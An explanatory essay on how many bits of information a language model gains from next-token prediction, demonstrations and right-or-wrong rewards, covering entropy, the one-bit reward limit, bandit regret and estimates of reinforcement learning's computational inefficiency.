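# How much a model learns from rewards, demonstrations and predictive targets

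## Three ways to train a model, and how information is measured

A language model is a program that takes text and gives the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words, pieces of words, digits and symbols, and the vocabulary has perhaps 100,000 of them. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that start out random. Training changes the weights a little at a time, in response to some signal about what the model should have produced.

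Developers train models with three main kinds of signal. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of existing text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to reproduce demonstrations, which are examples of the behaviour the developers want. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts at a task and receives a reward, often a single number for the whole attempt.

These signals differ greatly in size. A demonstration of a thousand tokens supplies a thousand targets, while an attempt of the same length may earn only a single reward of 0 or 1. This makes reinforcement learning look very slow, and researchers have argued about this since at least 2016. To judge the argument, we need a way to measure how much information a signal conveys and some idea of what that measure leaves out.

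### One sum, trained three ways

The answer to "What is 5 + 2 × 3?" is 11, because multiplication comes before addition. Someone who adds first gets 21.

Suppose a web page in the pretraining data contains the line "5 + 2 × 3 = 11, since multiplication comes first." At each position, the model receives the text so far and outputs probabilities for the next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the page's actual next token more probable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes each token as the label for the tokens before it. The model doesn't generate any text during this process, and it gets a target for "×", "since" and "first" as well as for "11".

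For SFT, the developers prepare a question and a worked answer, such as "Multiply first: 2 × 3 = 6. Then 5 + 6 = 11." The procedure is the same, except that the question usually serves only as context. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026), which describes the training of a model for embodied agents, uses a typical arrangement in which the assistant's reasoning, replies and actions count as targets, while the user's messages and tool results do not. Again the model writes nothing. Even if it would have begun with "5 + 2 = 7", the procedure gives it the demonstration's words instead and moves on to the next position.

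Reinforcement learning starts from the question alone. The software draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the attempt, called a rollout or episode, is complete. Suppose the model produces four rollouts. One ends in 11, two add first and end in 21, and the last multiplies first but takes 2 × 3 to be 8 and ends in 13. A checking program compares each final answer with 11 and returns 1 for the first rollout and 0 for the others. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful rollout and lowers it for those in the others. The grader can also be a second model that has learned to score text, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

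The checker has the right answer but never shows it to the model. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a similar example in which a model answers 21. The model learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic mistake. In the four rollouts above, the one that ended in 13 had the order right but got the multiplication wrong. Training makes its correct first step less likely along with the incorrect multiplication.

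### The two formulas

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, write both methods in one notation, which makes them easy to compare. The loss for SFT, the quantity that training tries to make small, is (with slightly simplified symbols)

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

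Here θ stands for the model's weights and π<sub>θ</sub> for the probabilities it computes with them. The question is x, and the demonstration is y, which is |y| tokens long. The token at position t is y<sub>t</sub>, and y<sub><t</sub> means all the tokens before it. 𝒟 is the collection of question-and-demonstration pairs, and 𝔼 denotes the average over that collection. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Because of the minus sign, the loss is large wherever the model assigned a low probability to the token in the demonstration.

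Pretraining uses the same formula with x left empty, so every token of the document belongs to y. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) therefore treats pretraining and SFT as one objective applied to fixed data from outside the model.

For reinforcement learning, the rule is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\,\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

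J(θ) is the model's average reward. The gradient, ∇<sub>θ</sub>, is the direction of change in the weights that most quickly increases the quantity after it. 𝒟 now supplies only questions. The text y is a rollout, which the model itself produced (y ∼ π<sub>θ</sub>), instead of a demonstration. R(y) is the reward for the rollout. It has no index t, so the same number multiplies the term for every token, whether the rollout is ten tokens long or a hundred thousand.

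In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats the language model as the policy, the choice of the next token as an action, and the text so far as the state.

With rewards of 0 and 1, failures contribute nothing to the update because their terms in the formula are zero. Developers therefore usually replace the reward with the *advantage*, which is the reward minus a baseline. If the baseline is the mean of the four rewards (1/4), the rollout that reached 11 has an advantage of +3/4 and each of the others has −1/4. Subtracting the baseline makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the variant in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025), also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group,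 which is about 0.43 here, giving advantages of roughly +1.73 and −0.58.

The formulas for SFT and policy gradients are closely related. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats SFT as a policy gradient in which the text comes from a fixed data set and the advantage is always 1. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) goes further and rewrites SFT as if the model had produced the text itself. In this version, rollouts are drawn from the model, and a rollout gets a reward of 1 only if it copies the demonstration word for word. If the model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing that exact text, one rollout in a thousand gets a reward on average. Multiplying that rollout's gradient by 1,000, the inverse of the probability, makes the average equal to the SFT gradient. A correct solution in different words would get no reward. However, SFT doesn't require sampling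 these rollouts, because the demonstration directly supplies a text that the model would rarely, or in practice never, have found.

### On-policy data and the outer loop

Data is *on-policy* if the current model produced it and *off-policy* if it came from a person, another model or a much earlier version of the same model. The policy gradient above assumes on-policy data, so the model has to write new rollouts as its weights change. Thinking Machines compare on-policy reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach. The player practices in positions from her own games, but learns only who won. Learning from another model's text is like watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but in positions that a novice seldom reaches.

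A model's weights do not change during an episode. The model can still correct itself, for example by writing "5 + 2 = 7, and 7 × 3 = 21. No, multiplication comes first, so 5 + 6 = 11", or by running a program it has written, reading the error message and fixing the fault. These corrections rely on the text so far, and they don't carry over to a new episode unless somebody copies the text across or training changes the weights. *Outer-loop* reinforcement learning changes the weights according to the outcomes of whole episodes. The model may read pages of error messages during an episode, while the outer loop receives only a single 0 or 1 for it. When people call reinforcement learning's signal narrow, they mean this outer-loop signal.

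### Bits, surprisal and entropy

One *bit* is the information gained from learning the outcome of a fair yes-or-no question, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. For outcomes that are not equally likely, the measure is *surprisal*, minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model had given to what it then observed:

$$s = -\log_2 p$$

A token the model gave probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit. At probability 1/8 the surprisal is 3 bits, the same as for three fair coins all landing heads, and at probability 1 it is zero. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their surprisals add. Three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1 have a total surprisal of 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 bits. The SFT loss is this sum averaged over demonstrations, though training software normally uses natural logarithms, whose unit is about 1.44 bits.

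*Entropy* is the surprisal one expects before looking. It weights the surprisal of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict. Suppose the model predicts the answer to the sum and gives a probability of 1/2 to "11", 1/4 to "21", and 1/8 each to "13" and "10". The entropy of this prediction is 1.75 bits. The surprisal is 1 bit if the page has "11" and 3 bits if it has "13".

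So the wrong answer carries more bits than the right one, and a misprint that the model had given a 1 in 1,024 chance would carry 10 bits. Surprisal measures how unexpected an observation is to the model, not whether it is true or worth learning. It also depends on which model is used and how far it has been trained, so the same token may carry 3 bits early in training and almost none later.

### LeCun's cake

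The ranking of training methods by bits became famous through a slide. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2016. Most of the cake was unsupervised learning (learning from data without human labels), the icing was supervised learning, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. In 2019, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), he changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised", his term for training in which the data supplies its own targets. Next-token prediction is the obvious example. The figures on LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, are these:

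| Method | What the machine predicts | Information per sample |
|---|---|---|
| "Pure" reinforcement learning | one reward, once in a while | a few bits for some samples |
| Supervised learning | a category or a few numbers for each input | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Self-supervised learning | any part of the input from any part it has observed | millions of bits |

LeCun had a reason for caring about the count. LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, quotes the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who noted that the brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and a life lasts about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds. To pin down that many adjustable connections one needs something like 10<sup>5</sup> constraints per second, and only the stream of perception delivers so much. Rewards and labels are far too rare. As evidence that reinforcement learning is slow, LeCun (2019), in *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation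 Learning*, cites a system that needed 83 hours of play to reach a level on Atari games that people reach in 15 minutes. That system had no pretraining to build on, so the comparison tells us little about a language model that begins reinforcement learning with most of its knowledge in place. (LeCun himself drew the lesson that machines should learn to predict the world and then plan.)

LeCun's worked example in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun* episode makes it fairly clear that the figures measure the size of the target. An image label that picks one of 1,000 categories is "a little less than 10 bits", the base-2 logarithm of 1,000, which is the surprisal for a learner that considers all categories equally likely. The millions for self-supervised learning come from video, where one colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels takes up about 1.6 million bits in raw form. Text is much smaller.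 If every word, number and sign in the worked answer above is one token, the demonstration has 16 tokens. Choosing each token from 100,000 equally likely entries takes 16.6 bits, so the demonstration is about 266 bits. A reward of 0 or 1 is one bit.

The size of a target is only an upper limit on what an average learner without prior knowledge could get from it, and real learners rarely start without prior knowledge. A model that already gives probability 0.9 to each of the 16 tokens gets about 2.4 bits from the whole demonstration, not 266. The headings on LeCun's slides did not make this distinction clear. In 2017 he asked how much information the machine needs to predict, and in 2019 he asked how much it is given, but he put the same figures under both headings.

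New information is not always useful. If the model predicted "Next" where the demonstration has "Then", the unexpected word adds several bits but does not help with the arithmetic. In 2017 LeCun wrote "But these are unreliable bits!" under the "millions of bits", and by 2022 he was proposing architectures that need not predict every detail of the input. A blog post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), accepts that language models get far more bits from next-token prediction than from rewards, but argues that most of those bits have little to do with success at any particular task. Counting targets can also overstate how much a model learns. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that two different positions in a text can push the weights in nearly the same direction, so the second target adds little to the first.

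Reinforcement-learning researchers objected that the cherry need not be so small. According to Synced, DeepMind researchers responded with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, and Pieter Abbeel of UC Berkeley showed it in a 2017 talk alongside Hindsight Experience Replay. This method treats whatever a failed attempt achieved as if it had been the goal. Of the four rollouts above, the one that ended in 21 would become a correct answer to a different question, "What is (5 + 2) × 3?" The few bits on LeCun's slide therefore apply to rewards that arrive once per attempt and measure success at one fixed goal. Developers often reward language models this way too.

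## How many bits one reward or one demonstration can carry

A reward of 0 or 1 takes one bit to store, but a learner usually gains much less than one bit from it. The amount depends on how well the learner could have predicted the reward. A model that fails a task nearly every time learns almost nothing from one more failure.

Communications engineers usually try to send as many bits per second as possible. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, apply the same mathematics to reinforcement learning and point out that bits there are only a means to reward. A count of bits sets an upper limit on what a learner can find out.

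### A hidden answer among 1,024 options

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 options is right and the learner has no reason to prefer any of them. Its uncertainty is log<sub>2</sub> 1,024 = 10 bits. If somebody shows it the answer, it gains all 10 bits at once.

Now suppose that the learner has to guess, and receives only "right" or "wrong". A right guess has a probability of 1/1,024 and a surprisal of 10 bits. A wrong guess has a surprisal of log<sub>2</sub>(1,024/1,023), or about 0.0014 bits. On average, one guess gives

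$$\frac{1}{1024}\times 10 \;+\; \frac{1023}{1024}\times 0.0014 \;\approx\; 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

A learner that crosses off each wrong option needs about 512 guesses on average to find the right one among 1,024 equally likely options. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* notes that when one action gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0, a learner can do no better than try every action. The bits still add up to 10 by the time the learner knows the right option. The first guess gives 0.011 bits, a guess between the last two options gives a full bit, and the average is about 0.02 bits per guess.

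Ten guesses are usually not enough to find the right answer among 1,024 options, even though identifying it takes 10 bits and a right-or-wrong reward can carry up to 1 bit. Ten yes-or-no questions would be enough if each one split the remaining options in half, as "Is it among the first 512?" does. But from a right-or-wrong reward, the model learns only whether the one option it guessed is correct.

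The figure of 512 also assumes that the learner never repeats a failed guess. A learner that guesses at random and may repeat itself needs 1,024 guesses on average. Policy-gradient training keeps no list of failures; it makes a failed attempt slightly less likely and then normally discards it. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* uses coin tossing to show what a learner loses by keeping only a policy. If two coins seem equally likely to be the better bet, one more toss should change that belief a lot after three tosses but hardly at all after three thousand. The policy is the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell how much to change it. The tutorial suggests that this may be why such methods need so much data.

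A blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, tested a small neural network that had to memorise one value out of N, with ten runs per condition. When the training data contained the value, the network learned it in 2 episodes at every size of N. With a right-or-wrong reward, it took 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500. All three counts are larger than N, so the network did no better than guessing without a memory. The post fits a growth rate of N<sup>0.89</sup> and interprets it as slightly better than random search, but the exponent is below 1 mainly because the smallest game took almost twice as many episodes as it had options. The post also calculates a 6.6-fold advantage per episode at N = 100 by dividing the 6.6 bits in the value by 1 bit for the reward. The measured gap was about 65-fold, because the reward for a first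 guess among 100 options carries only 0.08 bits.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit

The same reasoning works for any task with a right-or-wrong reward. Call the hidden answer S, the model's attempt Y and the reward R. The *mutual information* between S and R is the expected drop in uncertainty about S when the learner observes R:

$$I(S;R) = H(S) - H(S\mid R)$$

H(S | R) is the entropy of S that remains, on average, after the learner has seen R. The other tool is the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem that no calculation on some data can increase the information that the data contain about something else. If g is the change that training makes to the weights, then

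$$I(g;S)\;\le\; I(Y,R;S)\;=\;I(Y;S)+I(R;S\mid Y)\;=\;H(R\mid Y)\;\le\; h(p)\;\le\; 1$$

1. The training software computes g from the attempt and the reward, so by the data-processing inequality g contains no more information about S than the two of them together.
2. That joint information splits into what the attempt gives and what the reward adds to it. The model wrote the attempt from its own probabilities, before any grading, so I(Y;S) is zero.
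3. What the reward adds is H(R | Y) − H(R | Y, S). Once the attempt and the right answer are both fixed, a reliable checker can return only one verdict, so the subtracted term is zero. A noisy grader makes this term positive, and the reward then carries less.
4. Knowing the attempt cannot, on average, make the reward harder to predict. H(R | Y) is therefore at most the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with success rate p:

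$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a success-or-failure reward is highest, at 1 bit, when the success rate is 50%, and falls to zero when success or failure is certain. It is 0.47 bits at success rates of 10% and 90%, and 0.08 bits at 1% and 99%.

A single reward can have a surprisal well above one bit. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, that success has a surprisal of about 20 bits, and it may be reasonable for it to change the model more than a routine success does. But averaged over the million attempts, it contributes only 0.00002 bits per attempt.

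Some developers now try to keep training near the success rate at which a reward carries the most information. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) describes a method for software and mathematics tasks that steers groups of rollouts towards half successes and half failures. Training systems often discard groups in which every rollout has the same reward, but in the paper's training runs many of the remaining groups were still as lopsided as one success in eight. At a success rate of 1/8, a reward has an entropy of 0.54 bits, and a group of eight has a 34% chance of containing no successes. At 1/2, the entropy is 1 bit and the chance of eight identical rewards is below 1%. A balanced group of eight also contains 16 pairs of a success and a failure to compare, against 7 in a group with one success.

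### Several attempts at the same problem

GRPO and similar methods grade several rollouts of one problem together. Morris and colleagues count k · H(R) bits for k rollouts, which is at most k bits. A stricter limit often applies when the problem has a single right answer.

Suppose K attempts contain M distinct answers. If one of these is right, the pattern of rewards shows which one, and there are M such patterns. If none is right, all the rewards are 0. That makes M + 1 possible patterns, so the rewards carry at most

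$$\log_2(M+1) \text{ bits}$$

The four rollouts for 5 + 2 × 3 ended in 11, 21, 21 and 13. Only three of these answers are distinct, so their rewards carry at most 2 bits rather than 4. Grading the second 21 adds no information because it gets the same reward as the first. The rewards carry the full 2 bits when the learner has narrowed the possibilities to four equally likely answers and tries three of them, because the rewards then identify the right one.

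In the game with 1,024 options, the rewards for eight different guesses can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> 9, or about 3.2 bits, but they carry only about 0.09 because all eight guesses are nearly certain to be wrong. If only three of the eight guesses are distinct, the rewards carry about 0.03 bits. Where many different outputs can be right, as with computer programs, one success doesn't rule out another, and the limit rises to M bits for M attempts.

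Subtracting the group's mean reward or dividing by its standard deviation does not add information. Both numbers are computed from the same rewards, so the data-processing inequality applies.

### What a demonstration is worth

Suppose that a random attempt by the model succeeds with probability a, that no attempt looks more likely to succeed than any other, and that a demonstration is a random draw from the successful ones. (Morris and colleagues make a similar simplification when they treat demonstrations as what the model would have written on condition that the reward is 1.)

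For someone who doesn't know which attempts succeed, a particular text y has the probability π(y) that the model gives it. For someone who does know, the failures drop out, and each successful text becomes 1/a times as likely. The information is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\log_2\frac{\pi(y)/a}{\pi(y)} = \log_2\frac{1}{a}$$

In the hidden-answer game, the chance a that an attempt succeeds is 1/1,024, so a demonstration again carries 10 bits. If one attempt in eight succeeds, a demonstration carries 3 bits, and if one in a million does, it carries about 20.

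The formula does not include the demonstration's length. A worked solution of a thousand tokens may have a total surprisal of several hundred bits for the model, but if the model solves one such problem in eight, only 3 of those bits concern which solutions are correct. The rest specify which of the many acceptable solutions the demonstrator wrote. Some of these other bits matter if the developers want the model to learn the demonstrator's method or style as well as how to be correct.

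The formula also treats the demonstration as free. Suppose instead that the developers find one by sampling from the model, keeping the successes and fine-tuning on them. They need 1/a attempts on average to get a success worth log<sub>2</sub>(1/a) bits, so the yield per attempt is

$$a\log_2\frac{1}{a}$$

Training only on successful attempts yields at most 0.53 bits per attempt, at a success rate of about 37%. The yield never exceeds h(a), the yield when training also uses the failures. In the hidden-answer game, keeping only the successes gives 0.0098 bits per attempt instead of 0.0112. A demonstration therefore provides a lot of information when a person or a stronger model has already done the searching, but a model that has to search for its own demonstrations gets no more per attempt than it would from rewards.

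### Graded rewards and preferences

The one-bit limit comes from having only two possible rewards. A reward with L possible values carries at most log<sub>2</sub> L bits. A mark from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.3 bits, and the number of tests that a program passes out of 15 carries up to 4. Giving separate rewards for steps or tokens raises the limit in proportion to the number of rewards.

Number the hidden options from 1 to 1,024 and the effect of better feedback is easy to see:

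| What the learner receives | Bits from the first one | Number needed to find the answer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 10 | 1 |
| The distance from its guess to the answer, starting with option 1 | 10 | 1 |
| "Too high", "too low" or "right" | about 1 | about 9 |
| "Right" or "wrong" | 0.011 | about 512 |

These figures are for an ideal learner. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* also trained its network with rewards based on distance, and the network did far worse than with right-or-wrong rewards. It took 7,004 episodes for N = 10 and did not finish within 10,000 for N = 100 or N = 500. The post attributes this to the network converging on near misses because they earned partial credit. In any case, a policy gradient uses the reward only as a multiplier, so it never does the subtraction needed to get the answer from a distance.

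Picking the better of two outputs also provides at most 1 bit, or 1.6 bits if the judge may declare a tie. Ranking four outputs provides up to 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders. Comparisons can provide much less than this when neither output is any good. Suppose the learner in the hidden-answer game submits two different guesses, and the judge prefers the right one if there is one and otherwise flips a coin. Each guess is equally likely to win, so the verdict's entropy is 1 bit. But the verdict depends on the hidden answer in only 2 cases out of 1,024, so it provides only 0.002 bits about the answer. Marking each guess right or wrong would have provided 0.022 bits.

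### Patel's two curves

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has used these quantities to compare supervised learning with reinforcement learning. He calculates bits per unit of computation by multiplying samples per unit of computation by bits per sample. For the bits per sample, he considers a question with a one-token answer, where the model gives the right answer probability p. A supervised learner sees the right answer, or *label*, which Patel counts as −log<sub>2</sub> p bits. A reinforcement learner finds out only whether its own answer was right, which he counts as h(p) bits.

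| Probability of the right answer (p) | Label: −log<sub>2</sub> p | Reward: h(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.014 | 0.08 |

Patel considers it very misleading to plot the curves on a linear axis from 0 to 1, where they look fairly evenly matched, with the label ahead below 50% and the reward ahead above it. He argues from scaling laws, the observed regularities between computation and performance, that every tenfold improvement in p takes about the same amount of computation. He therefore plots p on a logarithmic scale, which gives each of these improvements the same width. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens starts at p = 1/100,000, five tenfold improvements away from 1. The range above 50% takes up only 6% of this axis, and over most of the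 rest the reward carries a tiny fraction of the information that the label does.

The choice of scale is debatable. Scaling laws mostly describe loss, not success rates. At high success rates, it may make more sense to track the error rate, which falls tenfold when a model goes from 90% to 99% correct. A logarithmic scale for errors would stretch the right-hand end of the plot instead of the left. Developers also don't start reinforcement learning from an untrained model. But the table shows the gap at low success rates regardless of the plot's scale.

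Reward appears to lead above 50% because the two columns measure different things. The surprisal, −log<sub>2</sub> p, is for the single case in which the right answer is the one with probability p, while h(p) is an average over success and failure. A fair comparison requires averaging over the possible right answers in both columns.

Suppose a model gives 90% probability to one answer and 1% to each of ten others. If the favourite is right, seeing the label gives 0.15 bits. If one of the others is right, which has a 10% chance, the label gives 6.6 bits. The average is 0.80 bits. Guessing the favourite and receiving a reward gives less, 0.47 bits on average, because a failure doesn't reveal which of the other ten is right.

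Whatever the probabilities, the guess and the single right answer determine the reward, so by the data-processing inequality the reward can't give an ideal learner more information than the label. They give the same amount when there are only two options, since a wrong guess then identifies the other option as right. In the earlier prediction for the sum, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the label carries 1.75 bits on average and a reward for guessing the most likely answer carries 1 bit.

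Patel's curves are correct for a different situation, in which many outputs are right and the learner sees only one of them. Suppose nine out of ten outputs are acceptable and the learner doesn't know which one is bad. A demonstration of one good output gives log<sub>2</sub>(10/9) = 0.15 bits. Grading a random attempt gives 0.47 bits on average, because it identifies the bad output one time in ten. In this situation, the demonstration does not determine the reward for any other attempt, and a reward carries more information than a demonstration when the success rate is above 50%.

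### The gradient has billions of components

One objection to the one-bit limit is that training multiplies the reward by a gradient, which has one component for every weight and so may contain billions of numbers. On this view, the update must contain far more than one bit.

The update for one rollout is

$$g = (R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Y)$$

where b is the baseline. Anyone who has the weights and the text of the rollout can compute the gradient on the right without consulting the checker. With the baseline fixed, only two updates are possible for that rollout, one for success and one for failure, and the reward selects between them. To send the update to someone who already has the weights, the rollout and the baseline, it's enough to send the 0 or 1.

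The model's random choices in writing a rollout may amount to hundreds of bits. Morris and colleagues regard most of this as noise, because without the rewards the rollouts contain nothing useful for improving at the task. For example, a random guess from 1 to 1,024 contains 10 bits, but none of them are about the hidden answer.

The size of the gradient affects what effect one bit has on the model. The same reward can change a few behaviors or many, depending on which weights the gradient changes, and that depends on what the model has already learned.

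The one-bit argument has an exception in its second step. If a model runs programs or searches files during a rollout, the text includes error messages and file contents that it didn't write, so Y can contain information about the task before anyone grades it. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* makes a related point about learners that only try to predict future rewards. Their observations typically contain much more information that could help them act well, and they can need much more data if they ignore it. Outer-loop training with an outcome reward doesn't train the model to predict those error messages either.

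### What it costs not to see the other results

Learning theory has an older version of this comparison. In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, a learner faces K slot machines with different average payouts between 0 and 1 and plays one of them in each of T rounds. Its *regret* is the total payout it loses by not always playing the best machine. With *bandit feedback*, the learner sees only the result of the machine it played, while with *full information* it also sees what every other machine would have paid. Showing someone the hidden answer is full information because it reveals the reward for all 1,024 guesses.

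The best achievable regret grows as follows, leaving out constant factors:

- bandit feedback: √(KT)
- full information: √(T log K)

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, explain such results in terms of bits. In Thompson sampling, the learner plays each machine with a probability equal to its current belief that the machine is the best. Their analysis is based on the *information ratio*, which is the squared expected loss in a round divided by the information the round gives about which machine is best. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this ratio as roughly the loss per bit.

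If the ratio is never more than Γ, a round that yields i bits costs at most √(Γi). Over the whole game, the learner can't gain more than H, its initial uncertainty about which machine is best. The total cost is greatest when it gains this information evenly, H/T in each round, so

$$\text{Regret}\;\le\; T\sqrt{\Gamma\,\frac{H}{T}} \;=\; \sqrt{\Gamma H T}$$

When information is measured with natural logarithms, Γ is at most K/2 for bandit feedback and at most 1/2 for full information, and H is at most log K. The resulting regret bounds are √(½KT log K) for bandit feedback and √(½T log K) for full information. A sharper analysis by Bubeck and Liu, which Russo and Van Roy cite, removes the logarithm from the bandit bound. The learner may need the same amount of information in both cases, but the upper limit on Γ, the squared expected regret per unit of information, is K times as high when the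 learner sees only the results of its own actions.

With 1,024 machines, getting the average loss down to 0.1 per round takes on the order of 100,000 rounds with bandit feedback and 700 with full information. This factor of about 150 is smaller than the factor of 512 in the hidden-answer game because these payouts are random, so even a learner that sees every result needs many rounds to average out the luck.

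Prior knowledge and structure among the options can both make learning from bandit feedback easier. Russo and Van Roy's limit depends on H, so the limit for a learner that starts out 1 bit away from knowing the best option is about a third of the limit for one that starts out 10 bits away. If each option's average payout is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights, then d replaces K in the formula, because every result is also evidence about options the learner didn't try. A thousand options with 20 features are then about as hard as 20 unrelated options, apart from the logarithm. The hidden-answer game offers neither advantage, because the learner starts with no preferences and a wrong guess shows only that one of the other options is right.

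The number of bits a learner needs can be a poor guide to how long it will take to learn them. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* gives an example with only one bit to learn, which is whether the reward at the end of a corridor is 0 or 1. To see that reward, the learner has to choose "go on" at every step, even though there are smaller rewards for turning off. A learner that plans to gain information goes straight to the end and learns the bit in one episode. In a corridor with ten choices, a learner that flips a coin at every step reaches the end once in 1,024 episodes on average.

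## What each bit costs in computation

A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, whether the rollout before it is ten tokens long or a million, but the longer rollout uses far more computation. Patel's comparison multiplies bits per sample by samples per unit of computation, and for long tasks the number of samples per unit of computation accounts for most of the difference.

### Ord's estimate

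Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimated the size of this gap in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He starts with pretraining. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, so picking out one token takes roughly 16 bits if all are equally likely. Once a model has learned how common each token is, this drops to about 11 bits. Later it can also use the preceding text, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

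As a check, Ord assumes GPT-4 has about 10<sup>12</sup> weights and was trained on about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. At about 30 bits per weight, that comes to 3 bits of storage per token. The close match surprised him, and it may be partly luck, since a weight that takes up 30 bits of memory needn't hold 30 bits of knowledge.

Developers rarely publish the length of their reinforcement learning rollouts, so Ord estimates it from DeepSeek's disclosures about its reasoning model R1. The first version used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. He rounds this to "more than 10,000". For longer tasks, he looks at METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. Ord guesses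 that o3 wrote about 1 million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour and a half.

Dividing 3 bits per token by what the reward provides per token gives these ratios:

| Length of rollout | Ratio at a 50% success rate | Ratio at a 1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 3,000 | 37,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | 30,000 | 370,000 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 3 million | 37 million |

Ord's own summary is a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, which is a little lower than the division gives for his rollout lengths.

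### Writing costs more than reading

Training on a token that the model generates takes about a third more computation than training on a token of existing text, though Ord treats the two as equal. For a model with N weights, computing the probabilities for one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, and computing the gradient takes about 4N more, so training on existing text takes about 6N per token. In reinforcement learning the model has to generate the text first, which adds another 2N.

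The difference in time between processing existing text and generating new text is larger than a third. A graphics processor (GPU) can process all the tokens of an existing text at once, but it has to generate new tokens one at a time because each depends on those before it. The GPU has to fetch the weights from memory for every new token, and it often spends longer fetching than calculating. Generating many rollouts in parallel helps because the GPU can use each fetch for all of them.

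*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard set-up of 80 GPUs, of which 64 generate rollouts and 16 train on them. If both groups of GPUs stay busy, each token takes about five times as much GPU time as training alone would need. Some of that time is wasted, because when all the rollouts in a group fail or all succeed, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Khatri and colleagues leave such groups out of the update and permanently drop any problem that the model has solved at least 90% of the time, but they can do this only after the rollouts have used the GPU time.

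A factor of five is small compared with the uncertainty about which bits to count. A demonstration of 10,000 tokens contains 30,000 bits at 3 bits per token. If the model already solves the problem half the time, only one of those bits is about which solutions succeed, and a reward can also provide one bit.

Ord similarly cautions that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for that task. He also says that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from either signal. Partial credit could raise the limit for rewards. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

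He still thinks the ratio is too large to ignore. A million-token rollout can teach at most one bit. If pretraining taught less than that per token, a model would learn less than one bit from every million tokens it read, and GPT-4 would have ended up with less than one bit of knowledge per 100,000 weights, which is hard to believe.

### What a better score costs

Developers care about bits only as far as they improve the model, so Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) compares computation with benchmark scores. It contrasts the computation used for reinforcement learning with *inference compute*, the computation a finished model uses to answer a question. A model uses more inference compute when it writes a longer chain of reasoning before its answer.

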